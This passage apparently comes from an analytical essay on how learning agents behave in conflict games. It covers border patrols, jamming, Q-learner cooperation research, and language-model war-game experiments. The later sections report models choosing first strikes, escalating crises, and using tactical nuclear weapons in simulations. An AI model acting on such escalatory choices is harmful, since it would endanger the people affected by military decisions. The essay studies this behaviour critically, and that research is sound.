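If a radar and an aircraft's jammer each adjust ten times a second, and the aircraft spends 20 minutes of each patrol within the radar's range, they have 12,000 exchanges per patrol. Five patrols would exceed the 50,000 rounds that Frick's faster pricing programs needed, and 84 would exceed the million or so that Q-learners often need. At one adjustment a second, the figures would be 42 and 834 patrols. These assumptions are rough, and the comparison also holds only if both systems keep what they learn between flights and face the same opponent each time.

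Drones meet less often, but a military can pool their experience. If 500 drones with the same software each met two enemy drones a day, the military would record 1,000 encounters a day and reach 50,000 in under two months. If the enemy updated its software every month, the military would have about 30,000 recorded encounters with each version to study.

The two sides would still adjust to each other only about 12 times a year, far fewer than the pricing programs' rounds. Each adjustment can achieve more, however, because engineers can use every recording at once, while a Q-learner revises one entry in its table per round. The larger difficulty is that each side studies software the other may be about to replace. If both update on the same day, each new version will have been designed against software that is no longer in use.

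Real tests of learned air-combat agents involve far smaller numbers, such as the X-62A's 21 flights. Simulations can run many more. Black scored each of several models over 100,000 games at each level of difficulty, twice the number of rounds Frick's programs needed. But one research team controlled both sides in those games, and a military simulation likewise represents the enemy only as its owner understands it.

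That picture can determine what the system learns. In the earlier example, the system gains by provoking if the enemy retaliates less than about 58 percent of the time. A system trained on the assumption that the enemy retaliates 90 percent of the time will hold back, while one trained on an assumption of 30 percent will provoke. If both militaries underestimate each other's willingness to retaliate, their systems will clash at the first meeting, even if each would have retaliated reliably. Both militaries could use recordings of those clashes to correct their estimates at the next update, unless the clashes escalated so far that no update took place.

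Some events are too rare for recorded data to correct what a system learns in simulation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that designers would have to use simulated data to train an algorithm to detect nuclear attacks, because no large record of such attacks exists.

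## What AI agents do in games of conflict

Combat agents trained to win have little reason to hold back. Patrol agents are a harder case, because both sides usually prefer an uneventful day but each might gain by pushing the other. Researchers have let learning programs and language models play games with this structure. Whether the players end up restrained or hostile depends on the payoffs, what they remember and how often they act at random.

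### Hold or Press

Suppose two patrol agents from rival states meet repeatedly along a border. At each meeting, each agent either holds its position or advances towards the other side. Small changes in an agent's payoffs produce three different games.

| Game | Both hold | Press against Hold | Hold against Press | Both press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
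| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1 | −5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent earns 1 more by pressing than by holding, whatever the other agent does. The only equilibrium in a single meeting is therefore for both to press, and each earns 1, although each would earn 3 if both held.

In the stag hunt, an agent does best by matching the other's move. If the other holds, holding earns 3 and pressing earns 2. If the other presses, pressing earns 1 and holding earns 0. Mutual holding and mutual pressing are therefore both equilibria, and an agent's best choice depends on how much it can trust the other to hold. If the other holds with probability *p*, holding earns 3*p* on average and pressing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding is better when *p* is above one half.

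In chicken, each side loses 5 if both press, as when two vessels collide. Press is still the best reply to Hold, but the best reply to Press is now Hold, which earns 1. A single meeting therefore has two equilibria in which one agent presses and the other holds, and a third in which each presses at random one time in seven. If the other agent holds with probability *p*, holding earns 1 + 2*p* on average and pressing earns 9*p* − 5. These are equal when *p* is 6/7, so neither agent can do better by changing. They then clash at about one meeting in 49.

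### What a threat can do

In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint needs support from later meetings. Suppose both agents follow a grim trigger. With a discount factor of δ, holding is worth 3/(1 − δ). Pressing earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good when

3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ

which means δ must be at least one third. At a discount factor of 0.9, holding is worth 30 and pressing 13.

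This calculation leaves out the payoff for holding against an agent that presses, so the threshold would still be one third if that payoff were −10 instead of 0. But a learning agent receives that payoff whenever it holds and its partner presses by accident. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calls it the main determinant of the risk in cooperating. He simulated pairs of Q-learners and found that cooperation began to spread only well inside the region where a grim trigger would work, at a point that depends on all four payoffs. Across laboratory experiments on the same game, people's cooperation rates had a correlation above 0.8 with those of his Q-learners.

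Chicken needs a different threat. An agent that threatened to press forever after a provocation would lose 5 in every round in which the other pressed back, so the threat is hard to believe. Instead, after one side presses, the other can press forever while the offender gives way. This is an equilibrium of the single meeting, and the punisher loses nothing by it. The offender earns 4 once and then 1 a round, so the threshold is again one third. This works only if both sides agree on who offended, which could be hard after an incident at night or between two unmanned boats.

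### Two outcomes that sustain themselves

In the stag hunt, agents can stay at peace without threats, but they can get stuck in hostility just as firmly. Suppose each agent makes a tenth of its choices at random (an exploration rate of 10 percent), so that it takes the action it does not prefer in 5 percent of meetings. Against a partner that prefers Hold, holding earns 2.85 on average and pressing earns 1.95. Against a partner that prefers Press, holding earns 0.15 and pressing earns 1.05. In both cases an agent earns 0.9 more by copying its partner's preference. Copying remains the better choice at any exploration rate below 100 percent, because the partner is then more likely to take its preferred action than the other one.

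Agents can still move between the two outcomes through a run of bad luck. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, a September paper, study a Q-learner that plays a stag hunt against itself and revises its estimates after each batch of meetings. In a small batch, a few chance presses can make pressing look better than it is. In a large batch such accidents average out, and the rate of switching falls exponentially with the size of the batch. When agents rarely explore, the pair spends more of its time in mutual restraint if

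(both hold) + (hold against press) > (press against hold) + (both press)

With the payoffs in the table, both sides of the comparison equal 3, so neither restraint nor hostility has an advantage. Small changes break the tie. If pressing against an agent that holds earned 1.5 instead of 2, the pair would spend more time in restraint. If an agent that held while the other pressed lost a vehicle, making its payoff −1, the pair would spend more time in hostility.

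Militaries that retrain their agents on a month of recordings use very large batches. If this result carries over to such agents, two of them in a stag hunt would probably keep playing the strategies they started with.

### One round of memory

The prisoner's dilemma is the game that researchers have studied most closely. An agent that remembers only the last meeting can find itself in four situations, so it has 16 possible rules. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, list the three rules that can form an equilibrium when both agents follow them:

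- Always press.
- Hold only if both agents held last time, which is the grim trigger.
- Hold if both agents did the same thing last time, and press otherwise. Game theorists call this win-stay, lose-shift.

Always pressing is an equilibrium at every discount factor. Geng and colleagues give the conditions for grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift in terms of what an agent gives up by cooperating and what the other agent gains. In the Hold or Press game, an agent that holds gives up 1 and the other side gains 3. Grim trigger is then an equilibrium when the discount factor, δ, is above one third, and win-stay, lose-shift when it is above one half. The one-half threshold holds because an agent that presses against a win-stay, lose-shift partner gains 1 at once, but both then press for one round, in which the agent gets 2 less than if both had held. After that both hold again, so the loss outweighs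 the gain when 2δ is greater than 1.

Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is not on the list. The best response to it is to always hold if the discount factor is above one third and to always press if it is below, so in both cases an agent has a reason to abandon tit-for-tat.

The two restraining rules respond very differently to accidents. Suppose again that each agent takes its non-preferred action in 5 percent of meetings. Under the grim trigger, peace survives a round with probability 0.95², or about 0.90, so it lasts about ten rounds on average. Both agents then press until both hold by accident in the same round, which has a probability of 0.05², or one in 400. In the long run, the pair is at peace in about 2.5 percent of rounds. Under win-stay, lose-shift, an accident is followed by one round in which both press and then by peace, and the pair is at peace in about 82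 percent of rounds.

This matches what learning agents do. In simulations by Geng and colleagues, Q-learners that began by always defecting learned win-stay, lose-shift, and the grim trigger was unstable when the agents were patient and seldom explored. In the much larger set of simulations by Meylahn and Schäfer, the grim trigger was almost absent.

### Which rule the learners keep

Most pricing experiments gradually reduce exploration to zero, so each pair of agents settles into one pattern. Meylahn and Schäfer kept exploration and the learning rate constant, reasoning that a program in a changing market has to keep learning. Their agents move between rules indefinitely, so the useful measure is the share of time they spend in each.

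An agent abandons a rule when its estimates drift far enough to make the wrong action look better in one of the four situations. This is most likely where the true values of the two actions are close. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore compare the smallest gap between those values under win-stay, lose-shift with the smallest gap under always pressing, and predict that the rule with the larger one will dominate.

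In the Hold or Press game, ignoring random moves, an agent whose partner always presses loses 1 by holding once, and nothing else changes, so pressing is better by 1. When two win-stay, lose-shift agents are both holding, an agent that presses gains 1 and loses 2 in the next round, so holding is better by 2δ − 1, where δ is the discount factor. This advantage is smaller than 1 for every discount factor below 1. The prediction is therefore that the agents will mostly press, however patient they are, even though a grim trigger would sustain restraint at discount factors of one third or more.

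A higher payoff for peace can reverse the prediction. If each agent earned 3.5 instead of 3 when both held, pressing would gain an agent 0.5 and lose it 2.5 in the next round. Restraint would then have the wider gap at discount factors above 0.6. Random moves make restraint harder because they interrupt the peace that makes holding worthwhile. If agents make a tenth of their choices at random, Meylahn and Schäfer's formula puts the threshold at about 0.77.

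They tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and a rule that always gives the same answer gets at most 0.5. It scored about 0.9. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would fill most of the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would. In many runs where defection stopped dominating, the agents spent much of their time with one cooperating and the other defecting, taking each role about equally often. On a border, that would be a long series of one-sided provocations by alternating sides rather than peace.

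The rule is a heuristic, and Meylahn and Schäfer only conjecture that the shares of time settle to fixed values, but other findings fit it. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two Q-learners cooperated through win-stay, lose-shift if they learned slowly and valued the future. The payoffs were 1, 1.2, −0.2 and 0, in the order of the table above, and 1 percent of choices were random. The formula predicts cooperation in that game once the discount factor reaches about 0.41, because the temptation to defect is mild.

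When exploration and learning rates were low, runs that started from different estimates had still not converged to the same mix of rules after 200 million rounds. Two patrol systems would meet far fewer times, so in practice their starting estimates, which come from their designers, might influence the outcome more than the payoffs do.

### Restraint by mistake

Geng and colleagues find that Q-learners with no memory of the last meeting mostly cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if their initial value estimates are high enough and they explore in less than a certain share of their choices. For the Hold or Press payoffs, that share is 1 − √(1/3), or about 42 percent. The result resembles the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza found among pricing programs. Geng and colleagues treat the cooperation as an artefact of too little exploration.

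A similar calculation for the game of chicken shows how a single clash could lead both agents to stop pressing. Suppose two memoryless agents ignore the future and give each new payoff a weight of 0.1. Each starts with an estimate of 3 for Hold and 3.5 for Press. Both press at the first meeting and earn −5, so the estimate for Press falls to 0.9 × 3.5 − 0.5 = 2.65. Both now prefer to hold, and they earn 3 at every later meeting. A large simulation might behave differently from this hand calculation.

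Neither agent has made a threat, and either could earn 4 by pressing, but they learn this slowly. When one agent presses by chance while the other holds, the first agent's estimate for Press rises to 2.79, and two more such presses raise it to 2.91 and then 3.02. From then on it presses deliberately. Within two meetings the other agent's estimate for Hold drops to 2.62, it begins to press as well, and they clash. The first agent's estimate for Press then falls to 2.30, and it would take six presses against a holding opponent, instead of three, to bring it back above 3.

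Learners of this kind have to experience clashes to learn to avoid them, which is tolerable in a simulator but not between real ships. They are also easy to exploit. If one side fields an agent with a fixed policy of always pressing, a learning opponent finds that holding earns 1 and pressing earns −5, and holds from then on. Each side therefore has a reason to fix an aggressive policy before the other does, but if both do so, they clash at every meeting.

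### When pressing damages the border itself

In the games described so far, the agents' actions do not change later payoffs, but a real provocation may close a crossing or end a fishing agreement for months. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which defection has lasting effects. An agent earns 4 if both cooperate, 5 if it alone defects, −1 if it alone cooperates and 0 if both defect. If either agent defects, the environment degrades and both earn nothing until it recovers, with a 5 percent chance in each round.

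With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 40. An agent that defects against a cooperating partner earns 5 and then waits about 20 rounds for cooperation to recover, so defecting is worth only about 16 even if cooperation does resume. If the partner defects, cooperation breaks down whatever the agent does, and cooperating earns only 1 less than defecting. The prisoner's dilemma has in effect become a stag hunt, in which both cooperation and defection can sustain themselves.

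Geng and colleagues used actor-critic learners, which keep a policy and a separate estimate of how good each action is, and rewarded them for varying their choices. With a small reward for variety, a pair ended up cooperating from only about half of the possible starting policies, but tripling the reward led to cooperation from all of them. Even larger rewards weakened the agents' preferences for both cooperating and defecting.

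Exploration helps here because it makes old preferences fade. An agent that learned early to defect keeps defecting only if that still benefits it, and occasional cooperation by both sides restores conditions in which it doesn't. Among the Q-learners of Meylahn and Schäfer, more exploration made restraint harder. The two results are compatible because the games differ in how much harm a single provocation does. In the January paper, cooperation has a large advantage that agents stuck in defection rarely experience, and random moves expose them to it. In the Hold or Press prisoner's dilemma, the advantage is small and random moves mostly disrupt it.

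In both papers by Geng and colleagues, cooperation requires agents to give enough weight to future payoffs. The September paper finds a similar requirement when agents act on each other's reputations. It also simulates agents that choose between whole strategies instead of single moves and score each strategy by its long-run average payoff. These agents passed through constant defection and tit-for-tat, then kept cooperation close to 100 percent while cycling among other strategies.

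### Agents that have to learn how to fight

Hold and Press are each a single action, but a real agent would have to learn a long sequence of movements before it could threaten or cooperate. In the best-known early study of such learning, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained pairs of neural-network Q-learners in two simple video games.

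In the first game, Gathering, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from play. Firing earned nothing in itself. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful but learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. In the second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunted the same prey and earned more if both were close to it when it was captured. They learned to hunt together more often when the bonus for doing so was larger.

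Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the neural networks. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Agents with larger networks were better at the behaviour that was harder to learn, which was aiming and chasing in Gathering and coordinating in Wolfpack. A simple agent may therefore be peaceful only because it has not learned to attack well.

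Later work tried to design learners that cooperate. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other learns. Pairs of agents using it reached tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners ended up defecting. The method at first assumed that an agent could see its opponent's internal settings, which no military would allow. In 2021 Leibo and others at DeepMind published Melting Pot, a collection of such games that tests agents with partners they have not met in training. The 2026 experiment in which a mixed pool of training partners produced cooperation belongs to the same line of research, and its method needs no access to the opponent's program.

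### Language models in a security dilemma

The newest conflict experiments use language models, which choose by reasoning in words. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, by Maxim Chupilkin of Oxford, tests GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each round, two agents each choose whether to attack or do nothing. The prompt ranks the four outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma but gives no numbers. If either agent attacks, the game ends after that round.

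Chupilkin ran 320 games, 20 for each model in each of four conditions. Every game lasted at most ten rounds, but the agents knew this in only one condition.

| Condition | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in round 1 | Wars with a single attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 | 25 of 52 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% | 59 of 65 | 14 of 65 |
| Two agents, told there are ten rounds | 100% | 60 of 80 | 28 of 80 |
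| Two agents that can send messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 | 27 of 34 |

Because the game had a known end, several models reasoned backwards from round ten and concluded that they should attack in round one, as theory predicts.

Part of the increase in the war rate with three agents comes from having one more agent that might attack. If each agent attacked independently and as often as before, adding a third would raise the average war rate from 65 to about 71 percent. Most of the remaining increase came from Sonnet, which never went to war in the two-agent game but did in 30 percent of three-agent games.

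Fewer wars began when the agents could send messages, but most of the improvement came before any agent had read one. An agent could read a message only in the round after the other had sent it, and nearly all the wars began in round one with or without messages. These first-round wars fell from 51 to 33 when messages were allowed. Chupilkin concludes that communication let the agents build trust, and some of them did propose rules, such as announcing an attack one round in advance. But the prompt's mention of a message channel seems to have made the models more cooperative, perhaps because it led them to expect a partner who would talk.

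The war rate varied more between models than between conditions. Across all four conditions, GPT-5 went to war in 96.3 percent of its games and Sonnet in 32.5 percent. But a third agent raised the war rate for every model, and messages lowered it for every model except Sonnet, which had no wars to prevent. Chupilkin did not vary the wording of the prompt, and he warns against reading the results as evidence of how states behave.

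### No second meeting

Because the game ends at the first attack, no agent can retaliate. The experiment therefore cannot show whether language models would learn or use a retaliation rule, which is the point in dispute about the pricing programs. Only the loss of future peaceful rounds can deter an attack, and the prompt does not specify what those rounds are worth.

In Hold or Press, the better choice depends on what happens after an attack. If neither side earns anything more, attacking a peaceful partner is worth 4 and permanent peace is worth 3/(1 − δ), so peace is better whenever the discount factor is above one quarter. At 0.9, holding from the first round on is better even if there is only a 4 percent chance that the other agent is peaceful. If the attacker instead wins the disputed ground and earns 4 in every later round, attacking is better at any discount factor. Either reading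 of the prompt is reasonable, so the war rate of 65 percent partly reflects how the models read it.

The game resembles a disarming first strike more than a patrol or a jamming contest. If play continued after an attack, the experiment would be closer to patrols and to the pricing studies, and it would also show whether the models return to restraint after being attacked.

### Simulated crises

Richer simulations give the models names, histories and many options. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first prominent one, in which eight copies of a model acted for eight invented nations over 14 simulated days. Each copy could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Most of the five models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated even when the scenario began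 without a conflict, and they tended to enter arms races. In rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues caution that their prompts probably affected the behaviour, so the results do not show how such agents would act in general.

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which has the same title as the article on tacit bargaining discussed earlier, used newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and at the same time chose an action, which could differ from it. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender.

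Deadlines had a strong effect here too. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games, but used them in every game with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from the story's. His games also always had a winner, so the models had less to gain from peace than they would under the Hold or Press payoffs. That may be why one Sonnet model was so aggressive in his crises, while Sonnet never attacked in Chupilkin's two-agent game with an unknown end.

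### Reasoning from text and learning from payoffs

These experiments provide little evidence about agents that learn from payoffs, because the agents in them don't learn that way. A Q-learner starts with no information about what an attack does and updates its estimates after every encounter. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about war and strategy, and its parameters stay fixed while it plays. It can respond to what has happened so far, but in Chupilkin's baseline games it had almost nothing to respond to, since 51 of the 52 wars began before either agent had seen the other move. The decisions that started those wars came from the models' earlier training and the wording of the prompt.

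Language models and Q-learners differ most clearly when the players know which round is last. The language models attacked because they could reason backwards from the last round. A Q-learner that remembers only the previous meeting does not track the round number, so it could not learn to treat round ten differently from round two. The Q-learner would need a memory that included the round number, and many repetitions of the whole ten-round game, before cooperation could unravel in the same way.

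The reasons a language model writes down are also uncertain evidence of why it acted. Chupilkin is careful to treat them as generated text that varies systematically with the conditions. In the pricing experiments, researchers can check an explanation directly by reading the learned table and calculating what each alternative would have earned.

The simulations are more useful as evidence about systems that advise commanders, since those may well be language models working from a written description of a crisis. The two kinds of agent could also become more alike. Developers already use reinforcement learning to train language models, and a military could train one further on the payoffs of thousands of simulated patrols. Researchers could test the effect of such training at low cost by having a model play the repeated Hold or Press game, training it on its own payoffs, and comparing how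 often it presses at the first meeting before and after.
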